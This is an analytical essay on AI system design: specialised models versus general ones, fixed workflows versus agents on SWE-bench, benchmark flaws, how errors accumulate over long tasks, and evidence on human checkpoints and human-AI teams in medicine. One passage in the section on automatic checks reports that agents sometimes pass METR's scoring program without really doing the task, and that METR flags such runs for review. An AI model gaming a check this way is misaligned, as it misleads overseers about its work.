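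|---|---|---|---|
| Total training cost | 1 unit | 1 unit | 1 unit |
| Total parameters | 500 billion | 5 trillion | 50 trillion |
| Training text per model | 10 trillion tokens | 1 trillion tokens | 100 billion tokens |
| Training text in total | 10 trillion tokens | 100 trillion tokens | 1,000 trillion tokens |

Drexler concludes that the smaller models could together hold 10 to 100 times as much information, and could do 10 to 100 times as much work per dollar.

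The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on how much text each model gets. If the developer trains each 50-billion-parameter model on the same 10 trillion tokens as the large one, each takes a tenth of the large model's compute instead of a hundredth, so the budget covers only 10 of them. Together they have 500 billion parameters, the same as the large model, so there is no gain in capacity. Developers often give small models much more text than the rule specifies, because this makes the models better and they remain cheap to run.

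The sum also holds only if the models learn different things. To use all that capacity, 100 specialists would need 100 trillion tokens of largely different text, and there may not be a trillion useful tokens about cardiology. The specialists also need some of the same knowledge, since a cardiology model and a contract-law model both have to learn ordinary language. If half of each specialist's capacity holds the same general knowledge, the 100 models together hold about 5 times as much distinct information as the large model, not 10. The sum also leaves out any benefit from transfer between tasks, which a general model gets by learning them together.

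Drexler acknowledges two other difficulties. First, someone has to decide where a specialised model is worth having, choose its training data, evaluate its output and recognise its limits. The people with the expertise to do this are in hospitals, universities and engineering departments, and they rarely know how to train models. Second, the specialised models have to work together, which means choosing the right one for each request and passing the relevant context from one to the next. He accepts that these difficulties are why companies have mostly preferred to make general models larger, and that training one model on everything has been "unexpectedly powerful".

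He expects both costs to fall as AI helps experts build specialised components and then coordinates them. That may happen, but his evidence that it was already happening across the industry was weak. It came from an AI-written summary that he had not checked and told readers not to cite as fact.

Fine-tuning avoids much of the expense, as Drexler says, but it brings his argument close to Barnett's, because someone first pays for a large general model and the specialists are then cheap variations on it. Drexler's case is stronger on the cost of running a model after training. A model with a tenth of the parameters needs roughly a tenth of the computation for each token. Some large models narrow this gap by using only part of the network at a time, but a company that processes millions of documents may still save a lot by using a small model wherever it is good enough.

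These savings do not necessarily favour hybrid systems. Drexler expects AI to take over designing workflows from people, who would set the direction. Specialised components could therefore replace one large model, with a general model rather than a human designer deciding the order of the work.

### Biomni and specialist tools

Biomni, a biomedical research system from a Stanford group, is Drexler's main example of this arrangement. In his description, an LLM directs 150 specialised biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. Some of the packages contain other AI models, such as vision models, and an LLM-powered agent helped assemble the collection.

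A researcher might ask an LLM which of several genes is most likely to affect a disease. The LLM could look up each gene in a database, run a statistics package on the researcher's data and use a vision model to examine microscope images. It would not need to have memorised the database or do the statistics itself. Developers could also update any of these tools without retraining the LLM.

Biomni is good evidence that a general model benefits from specialist tools. It is much weaker evidence for training 100 specialised language models instead of one large one, because many of its specialist tools are databases and ordinary software. It also shows that a system with specialised components can work more like an agent than a pipeline, since its LLM chooses which tool to use next.

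*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) proposes a similar design in which a coordinating model divides a request and sends the pieces to domain experts. A company whose supply chain has broken down, for example, might add an expert in customs rules rather than retrain a trillion-parameter model. The proposed design would also let several organisations handle a task without one company owning the whole process. To arrange a medical appointment, a hospital's agent could query an insurer's agent and a scheduling agent on the patient's phone. Even if one model could do every step better, the hospital might not want to hand over its records.

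### Agentless and SWE-agent

Software engineering offers the clearest comparison between a fixed workflow and an agent, because researchers tested both on the same problems. These tests and the other comparisons in this section include no human steps, so they can show how to arrange the AI components but not whether a human checkpoint helps. *PatchPilot* (2025) divides repair systems into "agent-based planning" and "human-based planning", but in the second kind people only design the workflow in advance.

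In 2024 many developers were building agents to fix bugs. SWE-agent, for example, let an LLM search files, edit code and run commands, choosing each action after seeing the result of the last. In *Agentless*, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) asked whether this freedom was worth having, and built a workflow that always follows the same three stages.

1. **Localisation.** The LLM reads a bug report and an outline of the project, picks out suspicious files, and then narrows the search to functions and lines.
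2. **Repair.** The LLM writes 40 candidate patches, 10 for each of four sets of likely locations.
3. **Validation.** The system runs the project's existing tests and a new test meant to reproduce the bug, then chooses a patch by majority vote among the best candidates.

Agentless fixed 32.0% of the 300 problems in SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects, at an average cost of $0.70 per problem. SWE-agent fixed 18.3% with the same model, GPT-4o, at an average cost of $2.53. Replacing GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised SWE-agent's score to only 23.0%, so the scaffold made more difference than the model in this comparison.

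The advantage over agents in general was smaller. AutoCodeRover-v2, another agent that used GPT-4o, scored 30.7%, and several commercial systems beat Agentless, the best scoring 43.0%. Xia and colleagues used the reported scores for rival systems instead of rerunning them, and most of the commercial developers had not published the steps their systems took.

Much of Agentless's success came from the way it chose between patches. With majority voting alone, it correctly fixed 77 of 300 problems. Adding the existing tests raised this to 81, and adding new tests raised it to 96. The 40 candidate patches for each problem included a correct one in 126 cases, so a perfect selector would have fixed 126. An agent could also write several patches and test them, so these gains are not all due to the fixed order of steps.

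The fixed order also had a drawback. After the first localisation step, the search still included the correct files for 81.7% of problems, but after the next step it included the correct functions and classes for only 58.3%. *PatchPilot* points out that Agentless can't go back and look for a different cause when its patches fail the tests. An agent can, although in 2024 agents often became confused and made things worse.

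### What simple agents did next

The SWE-agent team later built a much simpler agent, mini-swe-agent. Its package page, *Nano SWE Agent*, describes the aim as an agent "100x simpler" that works nearly as well. The LLM writes a command, the program runs it and returns the result, and the LLM writes the next one. The developers report that Gemini 3 Pro scored 74% on SWE-bench Verified with this loop. SWE-bench now uses mini-swe-agent to compare models because the loop gives them so little help.

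SWE-bench Verified is a different set of 500 problems, so the 74% can't be compared directly with Agentless's 32%. But the scaffold became simpler as scores rose, so better models probably account for most of the improvement. This is roughly what we would expect from Sutton's argument. By 2025 a model could do by itself much of what Xia and colleagues had arranged in advance.

The benchmark has serious problems, however. Xia and colleagues had already found that 4.3% of the Lite problems included the exact solution and another 10.0% lacked information needed to solve them. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 Verified problems that models often failed. It found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, and that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, rated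 the benchmark "Flawed" in September. Faulty tests lower the scores and familiar problems raise them, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to new software.

Fixed workflows also remained useful for training, and can help produce models that later rely less on them. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes a family of reasoning models from Nvidia, uses a simplified version of Agentless for software tasks. The developers reduced the number of localisation steps so that the model could use more of its reasoning for the repair. Reinforcement learning could then target the writing of a good patch rather than a long series of actions, where it is hard to tell which action caused a failure.

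### How quickly new models overtake scaffolds

On two harder benchmarks in 2026, a new general model soon passed a system that someone had built around earlier models.

ARC-AGI-2 consists of visual puzzles that require a system to work out a rule from a few examples. On 3 February 2026, Johan Land led it with 72.9%, using existing models in a scaffold of his own. Nine days later, Google reported 84.6% for Gemini 3 Deep Think. A similar scaffold might also have improved the new model, but anyone who had adopted Land's only for its higher score would have had little time to benefit.

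FrontierMath Tier 4 contains research-level mathematics problems. Google's AI co-mathematician, a system for mathematical research built around Google's models, scored 48% in May 2026. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general flagship model, scored 97.6% in September, according to the technology outlet QbitAI. The scores come from different versions of the benchmark, because Epoch AI released a corrected set of 43 problems in June after finding errors in 42% of the problems across all of FrontierMath. The corrections may explain some of the nearly 50-point difference, but they seem unlikely to explain most of it.

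Scaffolds still matter, even for the strongest models. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with interactive environments that a system has to explore without instructions. On 3 September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, scored GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% with its standard scaffold. Astra scored 99.9% the same day with a second scaffold, which used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps from earlier steps.

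That is a larger gap than the one between Agentless and SWE-agent, and it comes from the scaffold alone. But Agentless contains a plan for fixing bugs, which would be useless for a medical review, while better management of earlier information could help a model with almost any long task. The model's developer also made this improvement itself and can supply it to every user. If the developer keeps adding such features, a business that builds its own pipeline may find it harder to keep an advantage.

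### When dividing the work helps

*Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) says a central design question is whether the gains from several specialised agents outweigh the new failures that come from coordinating them. This is hard to answer by comparing rival products, because they usually differ in model, tools and amount of computation at the same time.

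Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They compared a single agent with four ways of organising several agents, using models from three developers and keeping the tools and computing budget similar. On financial analysis, where agents could work on different parts of a question at the same time, a team with a central coordinator did about 80% better than the single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every team did 39% to 70% worse than the single agent. Teams also tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks.

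That last result suggests that dividing work between AI components will become less useful as models improve, at least on tasks of fixed difficulty. The teams in the study were made up of agents, so the result does not show how a fixed workflow would have done. Fixed pipelines did outperform searching agents in the comparison on published meta-analyses described earlier, but the agents had seen far fewer articles.

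In a systematic review, screening abstracts is easy to give to a separate component, and a small, cheap model may do it well enough. Working out why the trials disagree is harder to separate, because a component that sees only the extracted numbers may miss a difference in how two trials selected their patients. A general model that reads all the papers might notice it.

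## How errors accumulate over long tasks and what a checkpoint changes

The tests of Agentless and SWE-agent included no human steps. The basic argument for adding them is that small errors build up over a long task, and a human checkpoint can catch some of them before they reach the final result.

Suppose an AI component extracts the main result from each of 50 trials for a systematic review, and one wrong figure is enough to spoil the conclusion. Each extraction is right with probability *p*, and a mistake on one trial makes a mistake on another no more or less likely. The chance of getting all *n* extractions right is then

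*p* × *p* × … × *p* = *pⁿ*

A component that is right 98% of the time (*p* = 0.98) would produce a sound review only about 36% of the time when *n* = 50.

### Adding a checkpoint

Suppose a person inspects the work after each block of 10 trials. They reject 80% of the blocks that contain a mistake and no correct ones. The component redoes each rejected block from scratch until the person accepts it.

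A block is right on the first attempt with probability *q* = *p*¹⁰, or about 0.82. If *d* is the catch rate, the person accepts a wrong block with probability (1 − *q*)(1 − *d*), or about 0.04. Every other wrong block goes back and starts again, so the chance that a block is right once the person has accepted it is

*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *d*)) ≈ 0.957

The probability that all five blocks are right is 0.957⁵, or about 80%. The person accepts about 85% of the attempts they see, so the five blocks need about six reviews on average. To do equally well without checks, the component would have to get 99.56% of extractions right, which is less than a quarter of its current error rate.

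The same formula shows what happens if the person checks more or less often.

| When the person checks | Chance that all 50 are right | Average number of checks | Average number of extractions, with repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 36% | 0 | 50 |
| Once, after all 50 | 74% | 2.0 | 102 |
| After every 25 | 78% | 2.9 | 73 |
| After every 10 | 80% | 5.9 | 59 |
| After each one | 82% | 51 | 51 |

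Checking more often mostly reduces the amount of repeated work and adds little to the chance of success. This is partly because the table assumes the same catch rate however many trials are checked at once, whereas a person checking 50 trials in one go would probably miss more errors. The catch rate matters a great deal. With checks after every 10 trials, raising it from 50% to 95% raises the chance of success from 59% to 95%.

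The formula also assumes that redoing a rejected block is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. That is reasonable if the mistake was random. But if the component misread a trial because the paper reports its results in an unusual way, it may well make the same mistake again.

In the extreme case, 82% of blocks always come out right and the rest always come out wrong. The person then sends each bad block back four times on average before missing the mistake. The finished review is right 36% of the time, the same as with no checking, and takes about nine checks. If the person instead corrects the mistakes they notice, the chance of success is 83% with only five checks. A checkpoint where the person can only ask for another attempt therefore helps much less when the same work keeps failing, so it matters whether AI failures behave like random slips.

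### Ord's half-life model

Most work doesn't come in numbered steps of equal difficulty. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, dealt with this by measuring the length of a task in the time a skilled person would need. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of that time. Its success rate then declines with task length in the way that a radioactive material decays, and its 50% time horizon is its half-life. If *T* is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

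0.5^(*t*/*T*)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The model also predicts how far the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises. The chance of success is 80% when *t*/*T* = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon should be about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. On this model, an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have a 99% horizon of only 14 minutes.

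Ord found that the model fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's more complicated curve. He thought this was indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that all have to succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. This explanation matches the *pⁿ* calculation and makes a good case for checkpoints.

### How well the prediction holds

The best model in Ord's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio is 0.25, which he considered close enough to 0.32 given the noise. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that, across models, 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons, a ratio of 0.17 to 0.25.

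Later figures seemed to fit the half-life model much less well. METR (2026) estimated an 80% horizon of 27 minutes and a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a ratio of 0.09. For Claude Mythos Preview, it estimated an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes and a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, a ratio of at most 0.19.

The Opus 4.5 ratio is probably too low. In March, METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had raised the 50% horizons of strong models and generally lowered 80% horizons. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, fitted the same kind of curve to METR's published runs by a somewhat different method and got a 50% horizon of 2 hours 12 minutes for Opus 4.5 on the old set of tasks. The slope of that curve implies an 80% horizon of about 33 minutes, close to METR's 27. Most of the unusually large gap between the two horizons therefore came from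 METR's 50% figure, which had always been very uncertain, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

The slopes Zhao reports give the following ratios of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon. The newer set has 228 tasks, up from 170 in the old one.

| Model | Old task set | New task set |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life prediction | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| o3 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
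| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.2 | – | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.10 |

Every ratio is below 0.32, so a single constant failure rate does not describe these results well. Agents fail on short tasks more often than the half-life model predicts from their 50% horizons.

It is less clear that the ratio is really falling as models improve. METR warns that the two horizons are not independent estimates, because both come from one curve with only two adjustable numbers, so results on very long tasks can move the 80% figure. The set also has too few tasks longer than two hours to test the strongest models properly.

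Estimates of the 80% horizon also depend on the statistical model. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) estimates how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. For a model that seems to be Opus 4.5, it puts the 80% horizon at about 110 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but only 5 minutes on tasks picked at random. METR's figure was 42 minutes. A statistician who works with METR replied that his own version gave recent models 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. An 80% horizon is therefore a very rough basis for planning checkpoints.

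### Does the risk fall during a task?

By February 2026 Ord had changed his mind about the constant failure rate, accepting in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents become less likely to fail the further they get. His post discusses Hamilton (2026), which fitted a curve with an extra number, *k*, that lets the failure rate change during a task. A *k* of 1 means a constant rate, and a lower value means the rate falls. The values for AI models clustered around 0.6.

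With *k* = 0.6, the 80% horizon should be about 0.15 of the 50% horizon, much closer to the recent figures. If the risk really fell this way, it would make sense to put checkpoints early in a task, when the agent is most likely to go wrong.

But the same curve can appear even if the risk never changes within any task. Suppose half of a set of tasks are easy, with a half-life of 10 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 1 hour. Overall, agents fail 28% of the tasks in the first hour. By the eleventh hour, agents have already failed nearly all the hard tasks that last that long, so almost all the remaining tasks are easy, and agents fail about 7% of them in that hour. The risk seems to have fallen by three quarters, although it stayed constant within each task. Ord pointed out this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

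Zhao shows that running each task once cannot reveal whether the risk of failure falls, stays constant or rises during a task, however many tasks there are, because curves like Hamilton's are equally consistent with all three. Repeated runs of the same task can help. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time across a group of tasks. Two runs of the same task will both succeed 25% of the time if each run is a coin toss, but 50% of the time if the agent always passes half of the tasks and always fails the rest.

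When Zhao applied this idea to METR's runs, none of the main tests gave clear evidence that the risk falls within a task. The older data gave evidence against a falling risk for five leading models. The newer data were less clear, and the result for the leading models disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with people. The analysis also assumes that easy and hard tasks are equally common at every length, which nobody can check from these data. The analysis therefore weakens Ord's second explanation more than it establishes a new one. A better test would run agents on shorter and longer versions of the same task.

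### How reliably agents repeat a success

Repeated runs are also useful without a theory of the risk within a task. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) looked at sets of runs in which one AI model attempted the same task several times. In 83% of these sets, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. That figure would have been about 60% if each run had succeeded or failed independently at the rate expected for the task's length.

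METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to GPT-5's horizon at the time. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally plans six runs per task, and if each run were a coin toss, only about 3% of tasks would have the same result all six times.

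This means that an agent that has completed a particular task once is likely to complete it again, even if its headline success rate is 50%. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría (2026), who found that requiring four successes out of four shortened the 50% horizon by a factor of about 2.3 to 2.4, whereas the simple half-life model predicts a factor of 4.

However, these benchmark tasks were rerun from the same starting point. A company that asks an agent to process invoices each month gives it a slightly different task each time, and the differences may matter.

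### Choosing which tasks to check

If failures are concentrated in certain tasks, checking at fixed intervals wastes much of the reviewer's time. Suppose an agent completes 90 tasks, of which it always gets 30 right, always gets 30 wrong, and gets the other 30 right half the time. On average, 45 results are wrong. A reviewer has time to check 45 tasks and corrects 80% of the errors in them. If they choose tasks at random, they fix 18 errors on average and leave 27. If they can skip the 30 tasks the agent always gets right and check all 30 it always gets wrong, plus 15 of the rest, they fix 30 on average and leave 15.

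It is hard to decide which tasks a reviewer should check, and task length is a poor guide over some of the range. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each METR task is for AI models and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30. A rule that sends every task over 20 minutes to a reviewer would make little sense for tasks in that range.

The kind of task may be a better guide to what a person should check. Kwa and colleagues read through failed runs and found that agents still struggled when a task lacked clear feedback or required them to seek out relevant information without being told to. In a systematic review, a person might therefore check how the system handled unclear or missing trial data, and check only a small sample of the routine extractions.

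Another option is to run the agent several times and check the cases where its answers differ. This would find many of the tasks that the agent gets right only some of the time, but it would miss mistakes that the agent repeats on every run. A record of the kinds of work the agent has got wrong before would help catch those repeated mistakes, although the record goes out of date when the model changes.

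### Agents that correct their own mistakes

The *pⁿ* calculation assumes that one mistake ruins the task, but an agent that notices its mistakes can often fix them. If it repairs a share *r* of its errors before they do any damage, its effective error rate per step falls from 1 − *p* to (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). With 98% accuracy per step and *r* = 0.8, the agent would complete 50 steps correctly about 82% of the time without human checks, which is slightly better than the result with a person checking every 10 steps.

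Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied how errors build up by giving models a task that required almost no planning. Each model received a list of words, each paired with a number. At every turn it got one of the words, looked up the number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models could do the first step almost perfectly. But in the first test, where models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best model had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns.

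To find out why, the researchers edited the record of the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The more errors the record contained, the worse the model did at turn 100. Larger models had the same problem, although the largest were nearly perfect when the record had no errors. Correcting an early mistake could therefore also make later steps more accurate, which is a second reason for checkpoints.

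However, models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. They could also complete many more steps without help. GPT-5 managed 2,176 additions in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it would make about one mistake in 10,000 steps. Leading models now usually reason this way, so the spread of errors through the record is a weaker argument for human checkpoints than it was for older models.

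Sinha and colleagues had models add numbers, which is very different from running a research project, and counted any wrong total as a failure even if the model later corrected it. Their experiment therefore shows that models can avoid copying old mistakes, but not how often they find and fix them. Kwa and colleagues came closer to this by comparing failed runs, in which later models adapted to mistakes while an older version of GPT-4 repeated the same unsuccessful action.

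The run data from 2026 give only indirect evidence on self-correction. People in METR's tests did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict, and Ord suggested that people might be better at repairing earlier mistakes. Hamilton's later fits put people's *k* at about 0.37, well below the value for AI models. But the human results combine people of different abilities and tasks of different difficulty, which can produce the same pattern without any self-correction.

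### Why small gains per step matter

Sinha and colleagues also used the *pⁿ* calculation to argue against the idea that AI progress was slowing. If each step is right with probability *p*, the longest task that a model can complete with success rate *s* has about

ln *s* / ln *p*

steps. For an 80% success rate, that is 11 steps at 98% accuracy, 22 at 99% and 223 at 99.9%. The last improvement adds less than one percentage point to accuracy, but it makes the feasible task ten times longer.

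For a task of fixed length, checkpoints become less useful as models improve. At 99.9% accuracy per extraction, an unchecked component gets all 50 extractions right about 95% of the time. A person who checks each block of 10 could raise that to 99%, but almost every block they read would have no errors.

People may also respond to better models by giving them longer tasks. A task of 500 steps at 99.8% accuracy has about the same chance of success as one of 50 steps at 98%. Five checkpoints would help as much as before, but each would cover 100 steps instead of 10. People would do a much smaller share of the work, as long as they could still judge a block of that size. METR expects this to be a problem because an AI system that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take more human work.

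### Tests and proof checkers in place of people

A checkpoint can be a computer program instead of a person. In that case, *d* in the formula is the program's catch rate, and the program can check every step at little cost.

Mathematics has the most reliable checks of this kind. If a proof is written in a suitable formal language, a proof checker can confirm that every step follows from the rules, so its catch rate for invalid steps is close to 100%. Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant, but the statement is usually much shorter than the proof.

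Software tests are less complete, because they cover only the behaviour somebody thought to test. Tests helped Agentless choose between its candidate patches, but it still passed over some correct ones. Good work can also fail tests, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified showed.

Programs score the tasks in METR's time horizon measurements, but METR reports that agents do substantially worse when METR judges their work as a whole. Agents also sometimes pass the scoring program without doing the task properly. METR uses LLMs, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. So even with automatic scoring for every task, METR still needs people, though they can concentrate on a small part of the output.

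Automatic and human checks work well together if they miss different errors. In the example with 50 trials, suppose a program catches 80% of the bad blocks and a person then catches 80% of those that get past it. Together they catch 96%, and the chance of a correct review rises from 80% to about 96%. The person needs only about five checks, because the program has already caught many of the bad blocks. If the person and the program miss the same errors, the second check adds nothing.

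For much of a systematic review, no such program exists. Software can confirm that a number appears in a paper or that a table's percentages add up, but it cannot test whether two trials defined relapse similarly enough for the reviewers to combine them.

### Errors that show only at the end

Some mistakes are invisible in the block where they happen. If a review's eligibility criteria leave out an important group of patients, every screening decision can follow the criteria correctly, and a person checking the decisions one by one will find nothing wrong. The problem may appear only when someone compares the final result with earlier reviews.

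If one error in five is of this kind, a checkpoint that catches 80% of visible errors catches only 64% of all errors. The chance of success in the 50-trial example then falls from 80% to 68%. A final check might find some of the missed errors, but fixing them could mean repeating most of the work.

It can also be hard to find a sensible place for a checkpoint. METR designs its tasks to be difficult to split into independent parts. Its example of a typical task of several hours is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. A reviewer who arrived halfway through would have to learn that history before judging whether the agent was on the right track.

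When the work can be divided, designers can put checkpoints where separate decisions come together. At the second checkpoint in PARIS, for example, the researcher looks at the whole collection of papers and can notice that it lacks older studies, which nobody could see by checking the papers one at a time.

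## When a human step improves the result and when it worsens it

The calculations for long tasks assumed that a person at a checkpoint never rejects correct work. In practice, people also change right answers to wrong ones. If the AI is already accurate, these mistakes can do more harm than their corrections do good.

Suppose the AI is right with probability *a*, and the person fixes wrong answers at the catch rate *d* and spoils right ones at the wrong-override rate *f*. The final accuracy is

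*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*d*

so the person improves on the AI only if

(1 − *a*)*d* > *af*

Suppose a reviewer corrects 50% of an AI system's errors (the catch rate, *d*) and changes 10% of its right answers to wrong ones (the wrong-override rate, *f*). This reviewer raises the accuracy of a 70% accurate system to 78%, but lowers that of a 95% accurate system to 88%, because the better system makes fewer errors to fix and produces more right answers to spoil. Review improves accuracy only if the system's own accuracy is below *d*/(*d* + *f*), which is about 83% for this reviewer.

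| AI accuracy | Accuracy after this person's review | Highest wrong-override rate at which review still helps, if the catch rate is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | 21% |
| 80% | 82% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 86% | 5.6% |
| 95% | 88% | 2.6% |
| 99% | 89.6% | 0.5% |

To be useful with a 99% system, this person would have to spoil no more than about one right answer in 200.

The condition treats all mistakes as equally bad, but they often aren't. In cancer screening, missing a tumour is usually worse than calling a healthy woman back for another test. With the 95% system, the person is still worth having if the errors they fix are on average at least 3.8 times as bad as those they introduce.

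Reviewers who trust the AI more tend to spoil fewer of its right answers but also catch fewer of its wrong ones. A reviewer who approves everything does neither, so the review takes time without changing the accuracy.

### What experiments find on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared people using AI with people working alone and with AI working alone. The first comparison can show a hospital whether its doctors do better with an AI tool than without it, but a designer deciding whether to keep a human checkpoint needs the second.

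On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 in Hedges' g, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination outperformed both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

One experiment shows the split clearly because it used the same set-up for different tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time both at detecting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds.

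| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The formula implies that on the hotel reviews, people changed at least 5% of the AI's right answers to wrong ones, even if they corrected none of its wrong answers. It also implies that on the birds, they corrected at least 63% of the AI's wrong answers, even if they changed none of its right ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

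The results also depended on the kind of task. Combinations of humans and AI did worse than the better of the two alone on decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options. They did slightly better on tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images, but there were only 34 such results and the gain could be due to chance. Screening abstracts for a systematic review is a decision task, while writing up the findings is closer to creation.

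Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone reported on 420 papers about generative AI, almost none of which were in the first analysis. Again, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). On this scale, a difference of 0.2 usually counts as small and one of 0.5 as medium.

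Only 54 of the experiments had also tested the AI alone, and the shortfall in those was 0.20 after excluding outliers. AI agents did nearly all the work on this second analysis, from searching for papers to extracting results. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check, so the figures may contain undetected errors. The figures do agree with the earlier analysis, which is reassuring.

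Comparing a human-AI combination with the better of the human or the AI alone is also slightly unfair to the combination. Analysts identify the better one after seeing each experiment's results, and chance will sometimes have inflated its score, whereas a designer has to choose in advance.

### Physicians with a chatbot

In the best-known medical example, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024), 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients in late 2023. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references. Without knowing which group a physician was in, graders scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

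The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The trial did not measure why the physicians gained so little from GPT-4, so it does not show that they ignored better advice. More than half of them used chatbots less than once a month or had hardly tried one, whereas the researchers had refined the prompt they gave GPT-4. The scoring also rewarded complete written answers, which may have favoured the model over a physician in a hurry. GPT-4's score came from only three runs through the six cases, and the confidence interval for its lead over physicians working without it ran from 2 to 30 percentage points.

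Later trials were more favourable to combining physicians with AI. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians answered patient-management questions, which often have no single right answer. Those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues built a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate on a diagnosis. Physicians who used it did better than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, according to *AI Consilium* (2026), a review of these trials. But neither trial showed that physicians with AI did better than the AI alone.

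People who know less can gain much more from an LLM. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with an LLM chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. This is a good reason to give students the tool, but not evidence that their review would improve its answers.

GPT-4 is now an old model. If newer models are more accurate on such cases, physicians have fewer errors to correct, so they can improve the overall result only if they also change fewer right answers to wrong ones.

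### When the AI checks the person

A person can also do the work while the AI looks for mistakes. The same formula applies, but *a* is now the person's accuracy, *d* is how often the AI's advice leads them to fix a wrong answer, and *f* is how often it leads them to change a right answer to a wrong one. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians corrected 35% to 47% of their wrong diagnoses after seeing the AI's suggestions.

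Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses this arrangement with real patients. While a clinician types notes, its tool, AI Consult, runs GPT-4o in the background and flags possible problems with the diagnosis or treatment. The clinician decides what to change. From an earlier LLM tool, Penda learned that the next version needed to alert clinicians at key decisions without causing alert fatigue, where people stop reading warnings because they see too many. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

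*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published in 2026, reports a later randomised trial of patient outcomes, in which 103 clinical officers treated 9,691 patients at 16 clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower in the AI group, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

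The clinicians' work did seem to improve. The medical reference service epocrates reports that blinded reviewers found more complete notes, more appropriate diagnoses and sounder treatment plans in the AI group. This is compatible with the treatment-failure result, because nearly all the patients avoided treatment failure anyway. If the tool cut failures by 16%, from 2.0% to about 1.7%, a trial would need roughly 28,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction.

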